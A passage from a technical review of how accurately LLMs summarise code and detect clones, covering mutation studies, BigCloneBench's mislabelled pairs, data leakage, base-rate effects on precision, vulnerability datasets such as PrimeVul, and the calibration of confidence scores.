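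Newer models may be harder to mislead. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 overrode misleading names in every test on readable code, though these were single runs on variants of one JavaScript program.

### Summarise, change the code, summarise again

A program's intent is what its authors meant it to do, and its behaviour is what it does when it runs. In correct code the two match, so a correct summary doesn't reveal which of them the model has described. Khatib and colleagues separated them with mutations, small deliberate changes to a program's behaviour:

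1. They asked the model to explain a program, in a fresh session and with the temperature at 0.
2. They made one change. A statement mutation removed, repeated or moved a statement, a value mutation altered a constant or parameter, and a decision mutation altered an operator, such as `==` to `!=`.
3. They asked for a summary of the changed program in another fresh session.
4. A person compared the two summaries. If the change was identifiable from them, the model passed; otherwise it failed.

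The researchers chose human judges because word-overlap scores are unreliable when two summaries can describe the same logic in very different words. They decided against having a model rebuild the code from each summary and running tests on the result, because errors in the rebuilding could hide whether the summary had captured a small change. Two of the researchers independently judged the first 324 cases and agreed on 96.6% of them, and one of the two judged the rest.

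The study has 624 evaluations on 62 programs. Twelve were synthetic, written mostly by GPT-4 and edited by hand, with three at each of four levels of complexity and 27 mutations per program. The other 50 came from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people wrote to be difficult and absent from training data. The study tested both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on three mutations of each of these 50 programs.

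| Programs | Model | Mutated versions | Change identifiable from the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, single function | GPT-4 | 81 | 76.5% |
| Synthetic, single class | GPT-4 | 81 | 33.3% |
| Synthetic, several classes | GPT-4 | 81 | 28.4% |
| Synthetic, several classes and threads | GPT-4 | 81 | 17.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-4 | 150 | 49.3% |
| Human-written, mostly single functions | GPT-5.2 | 150 | 85.3% |

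GPT-4 did worst on programs that used threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time and can change the same data. Programs were also longer in the cases it failed, with a median of 116 lines, compared with 60 in the cases it passed. The more complex programs were probably also longer, so these figures can't show how much of the decline was due to complexity alone. Neither the kind of mutation nor its position in the program had a statistically significant effect.

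GPT-4 scored 49.3% on human-written functions, much lower than its 76.5% on synthetic single functions, the closest comparison. Perhaps the human-written functions were harder, or GPT-4 did better on the synthetic ones because it had largely written them itself. Its average across all the synthetic programs was only 38.9%, but that includes the classes and threads.

GPT-5.2 improved on every kind of mutation. It passed on 92% of value mutations, 88% of decision mutations and 76% of statement mutations. Statement mutations accounted for 12 of its 22 failures. Some inconsistent clones, such as the backup speed check that had lost its lower limit, also differ from their originals by a missing statement.

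In more than 48% of the cases it passed, GPT-5.2 also called the changed code a bug, predicted a crash or used similar words. That could be very useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model may be detecting departures from well-known algorithms without reasoning deeply about the code. Merge sort has a standard form that appears in many textbooks, but no such standard gives the lowest safe speed of a particular engine, so a model may have no basis for flagging `rpm < 600` when it should be `rpm < 800`.

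A mutation is an artificial fault, so these results are also relevant when an engineer asks for an explanation of faulty code. A summary that describes what the code was meant to do will be wrong where the fault is. Unlike the judges in the study, the engineer has no summary of the correct version for comparison.

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models newer than GPT-5.2. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and saw the same kinds of failure, but they used only one sample from each level of complexity, too few to give a rate. They did not test GPT-5.2 on the classes and threads. GPT-4's 17.3% is therefore a poor estimate for current models on complex code, and GPT-5.2's 85.3% may be too high for such code.

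### False summaries and vague ones

Khatib and colleagues found two reasons why a change to a program did not show in its summary. One was that some summaries of the changed programs were false. GPT-4 recognised a hash table, a structure for fast lookup, and described the code as dividing the table's size by its capacity to decide when to enlarge it, but the changed code multiplied them. In a merge sort, the researchers deleted the line that moves an index forward, and the summary still described the index as moving forward.

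In other cases the summary was too general to show the change. A function called `find` follows links from one element to the root of its group and returns the root. The researchers changed `return i` to `return`, so the function returned nothing. The summaries before and after the change both said that the function finds the root, and neither mentioned what it returns. The study treats this as a lack of detail, though one could also call the second summary false, since a caller never receives the root.

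The pass rates count both false statements and omissions as failures. When the prompt is the same for every program, the summary of a long program has less room for each line, which makes omissions more likely. GPT-4 passed on 17.3% of multi-threaded programs, but some of the other 82.7% of summaries will have failed because of omissions rather than false statements.

A vague summary can be true and still harm a maintainer. Consider this description of the engine-speed checks shown earlier:

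> Checks whether the engine speed lies between a lower and an upper limit.

The same summary fits the main controller's function, which accepts a speed of exactly 800, and the backup's, which rejects it. It also fits `rpm_in_range` after somebody has raised the limit to 900 everywhere else but forgotten to update that function. An engineer who reads the three summaries instead of the code will find them consistent and may see no need to test at 800 or 850.

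A summary can be thought of as describing the set of all programs for which it is true. The false summary of the hash table describes a set that excludes the actual program, while the set for the vague summary of the speed checks includes several dangerous variants as well as the actual program. To support a particular change, a summary has to rule out the variants that would make that change unsafe, but the model usually has no information about which change the engineer has in mind.

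In *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) call a description sound if it does not contradict the code and complete if it fully describes the code's behaviour. To test for both, they removed a function's body, asked an LLM to write it again from the description and the rest of the file, and ran the project's own tests on the result.

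With a single prompt, GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025, described 81 of 238 Python functions (34.0%) well enough for the code to be rebuilt from the description. Repeatedly comparing the rebuilt code with the original and revising the description raised this to 127 (53.4%). These figures measure the quality of the descriptions only roughly. The model may have failed to write correct code from a good description, and the tests had to cover only half of each function, so some incomplete descriptions could have passed.

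In a second experiment, Eghbali and colleagues selected 253 tests, containing 480 expected values, for which GPT-4.1-nano could predict every value from the code. When they replaced the code with the single-prompt description, the model predicted 70.2% of the values correctly. With the projects' original documentation, it predicted 58.3%. A generated description may well be better than the documentation a maintainer has now, but in this test it lost about three in ten facts about the code's behaviour.

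Some readers don't want more detail in summaries, although asking for it is an obvious remedy. In a 2026 study by Li, Chen and colleagues, four documentation experts from Huawei's HarmonyOS project reviewed summaries by GPT-4.5 and a specialised research tool. They rejected 57.4%, mostly for reasons other than inaccuracy, such as unsuitable technical terms or too much detail about the implementation. The approved description of one event-handling function says when the system calls it and that developers can add their own logic. GPT-4.5 added that the function notifies a listener only if the event matches an expected action. *Precision in Practice*, the paper reporting the study, gives this summary as an example of excess detail.

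The approved version suits a programmer who only needs to use the function, but an engineer who has to change it needs to know about the condition. Tuning a summariser to satisfy the first group could make it less useful to the second, even if its summaries contain no false statements.

### Invented and missing behaviour

Researchers have also examined summaries of unmodified code. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, checked 540 comments that three models wrote for 180 Java methods. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained an inaccurate statement, as did at least a third of GPT-3's and half of those from the open model StarCoder. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies have reported some of the same kinds of error.

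Some comments misdescribed behaviour that was plainly visible. One method returned NaN ("not a number") when a parameter was zero or negative, but GPT-3 wrote that it throws an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. A programmer who believed this might write code to catch an exception that is never thrown. The program would continue calculating with the NaN, and because any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, a check such as `dose > max_dose` would not catch it.

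Other comments referred to code that did not exist. GPT-3 described a list as containing every option added with a method called `addOption`, but the relevant classes had no such method. *DocAgent* (2025) describes the same problem in documentation for private code, where models can refer to non-existent methods, parameters or classes. It measures the share of mentioned components that exist in the program. This check would catch `addOption`, but not a false statement about a component that exists.

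*HalluJudge* (2026) gives an example from code review, a related task in which a model generates comments on a proposed change. The model flagged an SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, although the change did not touch any query. This kind of error wastes time, but a description of a safeguard that doesn't exist could lead an engineer to leave out a real one.

Errors can also arise when relevant code is missing from the prompt. A method may call others in different files, and the summariser has to infer what they do. Kang and colleagues found a comment that described a returned object as including its start and end positions in the source code. The object's class, which was not in the prompt, had no such fields.

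Maharaj and colleagues had Java experts check 411 summaries by seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Of these, 130 (31.6%) contained at least one false description. Only 303 of the 9,933 individual descriptions (3.1%) were wrong, but a summary contained about 24 on average, so a low error rate per description affected many summaries. The researchers attributed 52.1% of the errors to complex code and 13.2% to misleading names. These causes can overlap, since a model that can't interpret the code has to rely mostly on the names.

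Omitted side effects are harder to count, because the reader sees only what the summary includes. A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a result, such as changing a stored value that other functions use. Eghbali and colleagues discuss a short Python function whose documentation says only "Soft breaks", although the function also changes two stored settings that affect how later text appears. In a controller, a function described as reading a temperature might also restart a safety timer. An engineer who removed a call to that function because the reading seemed unnecessary would also stop the call from restarting the timer.

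A wrong summary saved as a comment can also mislead a model that later reads the code. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed LLMs' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. An engineer who can't check a generated comment may therefore do better to leave it out.

### Code typical of critical systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Python and Java. No one appears to have published measurements of how accurately LLMs summarise embedded C or Ada, both common in safety-critical systems. Research on such systems has concentrated on code that models write. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) is an automotive case study, and *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) covers checking generated code in SPARK, a version of Ada designed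 for mathematical proof.

The closest test used PyMedPhys, an open-source Python library for medical physics. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight models write tutorial-style documentation for it and four LLMs score the results from 1 to 5. Scores for faithfulness to the code ranged from 2.50 for Llama 4 Scout to 4.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hallucination scores, meant to capture invented content, are hard to interpret because the scoring formula treats a high score as bad, but the discussion describes the two highest-scoring models as having low hallucination rates. An engineer also can't tell from another LLM's score how many statements about the code were false.

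Code summarisers may make more errors on safety-critical code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that invented content is more likely with private code and proprietary interfaces, which models have rarely seen in training. Much safety-critical code is private. Engineers also need explanations of whole modules, but *Commenting Higher-level Code Unit* (2025) reports that most research has dealt with single methods. Old systems may also lack a reliable description to check a summary against. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes this problem in COBOL, an old business language, where the original developers have often retired and left little documentation.

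Embedded code also interacts with hardware in ways that the program text may not show. On some microcontrollers, reading a status register (a small store of information about the hardware) clears an error flag. In C, such a read can look like a useless line that reads a value and throws it away. The explanation is in the chip's manual, so a summariser that receives only the function could easily describe the line as redundant.

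Ada might make some of these errors less likely, because programmers can state limits explicitly:

```ada
subtype Engine_Speed is Integer range 800 .. 6000;
```

With the usual run-time checks switched on, assigning 750 to a variable of this type raises an exception. A summariser that receives the type's declaration can read the limits directly instead of inferring them from a series of comparisons. But the declaration is often in a different file from the function that uses it, and a summariser that receives only the function could omit both the limits and the exception.

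## What benchmark scores show about a tool, and what they do not

A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with a recorded answer for each, and a tool's score measures how often it gives the recorded answer. A tool with a high score can still do badly in maintenance because some of the recorded answers may be wrong, its training data may have included the test examples, or what it looks for may be much rarer in real code than in the test. BigCloneBench, a benchmark for detecting code clones, has had all three problems.

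### How unlike methods become a "clone"

Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, presented the first version of BigCloneBench in 2014. They wanted clones that no existing detector had selected, because a benchmark built from detectors' output leaves out whatever those detectors miss. Their source was a collection of 25,000 Java projects containing 24 million methods, far too many to read. For each functionality they therefore worked in stages, shown here for "Copy a File":

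1. They wrote a short specification ("copies a file") and collected six sample methods that do only that.
2. A keyword search picked out candidates. It accepted, among other things, any method containing both "read" and "write", and it returned 37,102 methods.
3. A judge decided whether each candidate contained the functionality. One person did this for all 37,102 in 134 hours, about 13 seconds each, and accepted 3,084.
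4. A program labelled every possible pair of accepted methods as a clone pair. With the six samples there were 3,090 methods, which make 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 pairs.
5. The program also paired each sample with each rejected candidate, which gave 6 × 34,018 = 204,108 non-clone pairs.

The later version has about 8.9 million clone pairs, more than half of them from file copying. Nobody checked the pairs themselves.

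The trouble starts in step 3. The instructions let judges accept a method that also did other things, related or not. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul give two examples of methods in the file-copying group, simplified here:

```java
/* Copies one file to another */
void copyFile(File from, File to) {
    FileUtils.copyFile(from, to);
}

/* Prints the program's settings on the screen */
void dumpConfig() {
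    IOUtils.copy(new FileInputStream(configFile), System.out);
}
```

The first method is one of the samples. The second reads a file and copies its contents to the screen. The judge accepted it, so step 4 made the two a "true" clone pair. Another accepted method is 762 lines long and copies a file at some point. BigCloneBench counts all three as clones of one another, but replacing any of them with another would break the program.

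Automatic pairing also multiplies the judge's mistakes. The judge accepted one method that doesn't copy anything but stores a long piece of text containing source code with file operations. That mistake put 3,089 wrong pairs into the benchmark.

### How many of the labels are wrong

BigCloneBench grades its clone pairs by textual similarity. Pairs that share less than half of their text are called "weakly Type-3/Type-4". This group holds 95% of all the clone pairs and is the part that matters for semantic clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 pairs from it, covering all 43 functionalities, and each judged separately whether the two methods in a pair had the same main functionality. Both rejected 341 pairs and both accepted 23. After discussing the other 42, they accepted four more. By their standard, only 27 of the 406 pairs were semantic clones, including 10 of the 211 file-copying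 pairs.

The two researchers estimate that 93.9% of the pairs in the group are mislabelled, with an interval from 91.5% to 96.2%, and find that the mislabelling may affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. These figures come from the version of their paper accepted by the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*; the first version, from May 2025, gave 93.3% and 139 papers. In an earlier paper, *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, they found that 86% of a sample were not clones and called for an end to using the benchmark to train models on code similarity.

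The error rate is above 90%, even though the labels started with human judgement, because of how the methods were paired. Both researchers agreed that the functionality was the main or only purpose of 189 of the 779 methods in their sample, or about a quarter. If a quarter of the methods qualify, both methods in a random pair will qualify about 1/4 × 1/4 of the time, or 6%, which is close to the 6.7% in the sample. This is only a rough check, because the real proportions vary between functionalities.

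Whether a pair is mislabelled also depends on the definition of a clone. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul required both pieces of code to have the same main functionality. The original judges were never asked to look for that, and many of the rejected pairs do share some minor functionality. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's title calls using BigCloneBench for semantic clones a misuse. But Svajlenko and colleagues had themselves described it as "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors", and their definition of a Type-4 clone requires both pieces of code to implement the same functionality.

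Wrong labels can make a good tool look bad. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also gave the 406 pairs to GPT-4o, which classified 21 as similar. Its answers matched the two researchers' on 97% of the pairs, and it found a logical error in one method that both had overlooked. Scored against the benchmark's labels, however, it would have had a recall of 21/406, or about 5%. Wrong labels may partly explain why o3-mini did so much worse on BigCloneBench than on competition programs. A specialised detector trained on the same labels has an advantage because it can learn to reproduce them. Its F1 above 90% shows mainly that it has learned which methods the judges put in the same group.

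The critique explicitly excludes the use of BigCloneBench for Type-1 to Type-3 clones, which depend on similar text, not behaviour. A team that wants a tool to find edited copies therefore can't dismiss a BigCloneBench score because of this critique.

### Running the code

Researchers can also check a label by running both methods in a pair on the same inputs. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CODEWALK*, did this with a sample of BigCloneBench's clone pairs, found that most gave different results, and decided not to use the benchmark. They don't report how many differed, so their finding supports the 93.9% estimate only in a general way. Their test was also stricter, because one differing output is enough to fail a pair.

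They turned instead to FEMPD, a collection of 2,195 Java method pairs that three reviewers had judged one pair at a time. Even there, execution confirmed only 994 of the 1,342 pairs labelled equivalent and 159 of the 852 labelled non-equivalent. The unconfirmed labels aren't necessarily wrong, because two methods may differ only on a single input that the generated tests never try. The two engine-speed checks shown earlier, for example, differ only at exactly 800.

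On the confirmed pairs, two recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, were right 98.8% and 95.3% of the time. Fang and colleagues then built longer programs by chaining methods, feeding each one's output into the next. With ten methods in each program, accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 73.3% for Kimi-K3. Both models identified at least 94% of the non-equivalent pairs, but they recognised only 45.8% and 51.3% of the equivalent ones. So a near-perfect score on short, isolated methods is a poor guide to how often a model will recognise a semantic clone of a whole module.

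### Test examples the model has already met

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. The model can then score well by remembering, which won't help it with new code.

Test data in clone benchmarks easily leaks into the training set because each method belongs to many pairs. CodeXGLUE, Microsoft's collection of tests for code models, includes a version of BigCloneBench with 9,126 methods and about 1.73 million pairs, so a method appears in 380 pairs on average. With the usual random split, nearly every method in the test set is also in the training set. Suppose the training set labels methods A and B as clones, and B and C too. Because the benchmark treats all methods in a group as clones, a model that remembers the group can answer correctly for A and C without comparing their code.

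Sonnekalb and colleagues suspected that this kind of leakage had inflated CodeBERT's score. They tested the trained model on pairs from the larger BigCloneBench, leaving out every method in its training or validation data, though some of the remaining methods still performed familiar tasks. F1 fell from 94.4% to 68.3%, and recall to 52.4%. F1 was 49.0% in the test described earlier, where the tasks were also new. More than half of the total drop therefore already appeared in the test on unseen methods, though the test sets also differed in their mix of clones and non-clones.

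Copies of a method can end up in both the training and test sets even when the method itself is kept to one. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) warned that large collections of public code are full of near-identical files, because software engineers copy files from other projects. Researchers can remove the copies before they split the data, but they have much less control over an LLM's pre-training, which may have included the benchmark. A tool will probably do somewhat worse on safety-critical code that has never been public than on a public test.

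### Scoring summaries by their words

For years, researchers scored code summaries mostly by comparing their words with those of a reference summary, usually a programmer's comment. *Improved Code Summarization via a Graph Neural Network* (2020) explains the two usual measures, BLEU and ROUGE, by analogy with precision and recall. BLEU measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text.

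BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In its common form, pₙ is the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and b is a penalty that lowers the score of a summary shorter than the reference:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

One form of ROUGE finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the generated text and the reference, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference.

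Take the original `get_min` method from the previous section, and suppose the reference is the correct description "returns the smallest element of the heap". Two possible summaries would score as follows:

| Summary | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns the largest element of the heap | No | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| gives back the minimum value stored | Yes | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The false summary shares six of its seven words with the reference, four of its six two-word runs, two of its five three-word runs and one of its four four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 0.057, and its fourth root is 0.49. The correct summary shares only the word "the". The false summary scores much higher on both measures, even though an engineer who trusted it could introduce a fault.

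BLEU came from machine translation, and its original definition allowed several reference texts, which gave a good translation more chances to match. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) notes that research on code summaries almost always uses only one reference. That reference may also be wrong. If it is a comment that a programmer forgot to update after changing the code, a summariser loses points for describing the code as it is now.

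Averages over many summaries are only slightly more informative than individual scores. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) reports a finding by Roy and colleagues that a difference of less than two points between systems, on a scale of 100, is not a reliable sign that people would prefer one to the other. Scores from two papers may not be comparable, because BLEU has several variants, which *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compared with human ratings. An average is also little help to a maintainer, who reads one summary at a time.

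The most relevant result for maintenance is from an earlier experiment which, according to *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023), found no correlation between a summary's BLEU or ROUGE score and how well participants understood the code it described. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* proposes a measure called SIDE, which compares the summary with the code itself instead of with a reference summary. Of the measures tested, SIDE had the strongest correlation with people's ratings of quality. That is an improvement, but fluent writing can also earn a high rating, and a high rating doesn't establish that every statement in the summary is true. Khatib and colleagues changed the code and checked whether the summary reflected the change. Tests like theirs come closer to measuring what a maintainer needs to know.

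### Rare clones and false alarms

Even with perfect labels and no leakage, a score can be misleading because the base rate of clones is much higher in many tests, where half of the pairs are clones, than in the real programs engineers search, where almost none are.

Consider a program with 1,000 methods. Comparing each with every other takes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons. Suppose 500 of these pairs are clones, and the detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly reports 1% of non-clones:

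- It reports 95% of the 500 clones, which is 475 correct reports.
- It also reports 1% of the 499,000 non-clones, which is 4,990 false ones.
- Its precision is 475 / (475 + 4,990) = 475 / 5,465, or 8.7%.

On a balanced test with 500 clones and 500 non-clones, the same detector would make 475 correct reports and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Its F1 would be 97% on the test and 16% on the program. Nothing about the detector has changed between the two. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p:

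precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is about 0.001, as here, even a small false-positive rate f can make most of the detector's reports wrong. For half of them to be correct, f would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

A test of ordinary size can hardly measure rates that low. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, o3-mini made practically no false reports on 700 non-clone pairs. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. For 700 pairs, that is 0.43%. At that rate, o3-mini would raise more than 2,100 false alarms among the 499,000 non-clones, against about 445 correct reports, though its true rate could be far lower.

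Accuracy is even less useful. The detector in the example classifies 99.0% of all the pairs in the program correctly, but a tool that always answered "not a clone" would be right on 99.9% and find no clones. BigCloneBench, by contrast, contains so many clone pairs that a tool that always answered "clone" would get an F1 of 98.4% on the full collection.

The example assumes that the detector is equally likely to make a false report on any pair of methods. Most random pairs have nothing in common and are easy to reject, so the false-positive rate may well be lower than on a test full of deliberately similar pairs. It could also be higher if the program contains hundreds of routines that look alike and differ only in a limit or a unit. The number of false alarms also depends on how engineers use the tool. A search of the whole program would raise nearly 5,000, but a search for copies of one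 dangerous function needs only 999 comparisons and would raise about ten, few enough for one person to read.

A team can estimate precision on its own code by running the detector and checking a random sample of the reports by hand. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed clones are scattered among hundreds of thousands of unreported pairs. One way to estimate it is to plant known clones and count how many the tool finds, though planted clones may be easier to find than natural ones.

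### How vulnerability detection ran into the same problems

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found a similar problem in the datasets behind learned vulnerability detectors, which predict whether a function contains a security weakness. If programmers changed a function in an update that fixed a vulnerability, several datasets labelled the old version of the function vulnerable. But such updates often change other code as well, sometimes only its spacing. As with BigCloneBench, the labelling rule applied one human decision to code that nobody had checked.

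Manual checks of small samples found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a widely used dataset, were actually vulnerable, compared with 60% in the later DiverseVul. Training data had also leaked into the test sets. Exact copies of training examples made up 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% in another dataset, CVEFixes.

Ding and colleagues built a replacement dataset called PrimeVul. They tightened the labelling, removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that a model could not train on later code and be tested on earlier code. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. PrimeVul also contains pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, on which GPT-4 did no better than random guessing.

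They also proposed a score that accounts for the base rate. It sets a maximum false-positive rate, such as 0.5%, and measures the share of vulnerabilities the detector misses within that limit. This suits safety work better than F1 because it keeps the two kinds of error separate. The limit would need adjusting for clone detection, which compares pairs of functions. For a program with 1,000 functions, a 0.5% false-positive rate means about five false alarms when the tool judges each function separately, but about 2,500 when it judges every pair.

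The 2024 scores are too old to show what current models can do, but researchers still use PrimeVul. *AEGIS* (2026) calls it the most rigorous benchmark for judging single functions and uses its 435 test pairs, each made up of two versions that share at least 80% of their text. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses it as the common dataset for comparing several detectors.

*VulValidate* (2026) audited 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. LLM agents rebuilt old versions of the programs and tried to trigger each reported vulnerability before and after the repair. The audit confirmed 20,510 labels, corrected 6,819 and left 8,520 unresolved, so one in four of the labels it could settle was wrong. Every detector trained on the original labels had a lower F1 when scored against the corrected ones. Retraining on the corrected labels recovered part of the loss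 for four of the five detectors on each dataset.

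## How engineers misread scores, verdicts and summaries

Engineers can misread a tool's output even when the tool has worked as designed, because the output often means less than it appears to. They may treat a score as a probability, an empty list of clones as proof that none exist, or the word "clone" as permission to swap one function for another. They may also read a summary of the code's purpose as a description of its behavior, or assume that highlighted code is the reason for a verdict.

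Researchers have studied unreliable confidence scores and some other conditions that make these mistakes likely. Nobody appears to have measured how often engineers make them, so the maintenance examples below are hypothetical.

### A score taken as a probability

The engine-speed check and the pressure check shown earlier have a Levenshtein ratio of 0.93. This ratio measures how similar their texts are and is not a probability. A learned detector's score looks more like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but it is one only if it matches how often verdicts with that score are right.

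Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

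ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in bin i and N is the total. With invented figures for a detector that has judged 200 pairs:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10

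Suppose an engineer has time to check only half of these verdicts and accepts the 100 most confident ones without checking them. If the scores were probabilities, about five of those 100 would be wrong. In fact 20 are wrong, and if one of those errors is a missed copy of a faulty routine, the fault stays in the program.

A low ECE doesn't make a tool useful either. The detector was right on 146 of the 200 pairs, or 73%. If it had given a confidence of 0.73 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores wouldn't have helped the engineer choose which verdicts to check.

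*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) examines whether better calibration makes it safer to accept some of a model's verdicts and refer the rest to a person. The study used seven models, from CodeBERT to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, that predict defects or vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Standard corrections often improved calibration scores, but the models still made confident mistakes, and decisions about which verdicts to accept did not reliably improve. One reason is that expected calibration error (ECE) gives no extra weight to the most confident verdicts, which people are most likely to accept unchecked.

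These models are small by current standards, and none of them was detecting clones. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026), lists clone detection among the tasks they have yet to study. Its results on defect prediction are more encouraging. After a correction based on the models' raw outputs, two models were right more than 90% of the time on the 80% of cases where they were most confident.

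A clone detector that is well calibrated on a balanced test may not be on a real program, where clones are much rarer. Suppose "clone" verdicts with a score of 0.95 were right 95% of the time on the test. If one pair in 1,000 in the program is a clone, and clones and non-clones are each scored as they were on the test, those verdicts would be right only about 2% of the time.

### What confidence in a summary refers to

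A tool can compute a confidence score for a summary from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long summaries don't score lower just for being long.

To test calibration, the study counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to the one a human had written for the same code. It measured similarity mainly with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's vectors instead of exact words. The cut-off was chosen using people's ratings of summaries for 210 Java methods.

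GPT-3.5 Turbo, Code Llama 70B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B were tested on summarizing 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python methods. Only 13% to 26% of the summaries met the standard, and the models' raw confidence was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.31 and 0.68. Asking a model to judge its own summary did not help. GPT-3.5 Turbo reported confidence above 0.9 in 94% of cases.

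Rescaling worked much better. The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw confidence into the success rate seen on other summaries. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.01 and 0.03, even though they always tested the curve on different software projects from those they fitted it on.

The rescaled scores were still only modestly informative about individual summaries. Virk and colleagues also report a skill score, which is 0 for a tool that always gives the average success rate and 1 for a tool whose predictions are always certain and correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.03 on Python, despite an ECE of 0.01, and the other two models scored 0.08 to 0.11 across both languages.

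The definition of a correct summary also limits what an engineer can infer from the confidence. A rescaled confidence of 0.8 means that about 80% of such summaries resemble what a developer would have written, not that 80% of them are true. Virk and colleagues show a summary that contained no false statement but fell short of the standard because it left out something the developer had included. Conversely, if the human comment is out of date, a summary that repeats its mistake counts as correct.

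An engineer about to change a dosing routine needs to know which statements in its summary are true. A single score for the whole summary, even a well-calibrated one, can't show this.

### "No clones found" taken as "no clones exist"

An engineer repairs a routine that can overwrite memory, runs a clone detector on it and gets an empty list. The empty list means only that no pair scored above the threshold in the files the tool searched. A copy may have scored just below it or be in a folder the search left out.

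A list with some clones on it can be more misleading than an empty one, because the engineer can see that the tool is working. Suppose the program has three other copies of a piece of code and the clone detector's recall is 90%. If its misses are independent, it finds all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Otherwise, the engineer will usually get a list of two, with no sign that one is missing.

The closest experimental evidence comes from code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted problems in small Java and Python programs and asked 29 developers to review them. For some reviews, the developers started from one written by GPT-4, which found 42% of the planted problems on average. It missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

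Developers who started from GPT-4's review found a median of 50% of the planted problems, the same as developers who worked without it. Those with the review added little to its findings and concentrated on the lines it had commented on. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without it. The review did not save time or change how confident developers were.

The incomplete review narrowed where the developers looked, though it did not make them worse at finding problems overall. That narrowing would be a serious drawback in a search for clones, since the engineer most needs to look in the places the tool has missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern in aviation and monitoring work, where people overlooked problems that a non-AI automated system had failed to flag. It uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to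 rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information.

Some developers are aware of the risk. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a review tool in industry, one respondent worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners about machine-learning components in general. The production problem they chose most often, picked by 19 of them, was silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning.

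### "Clone" taken as "interchangeable"

Some clones in a clone report, like the main and backup speed checks, do slightly different jobs. Engineers may still read the report as a list of candidates for removal, because they often remove duplicates to make a program easier to maintain.

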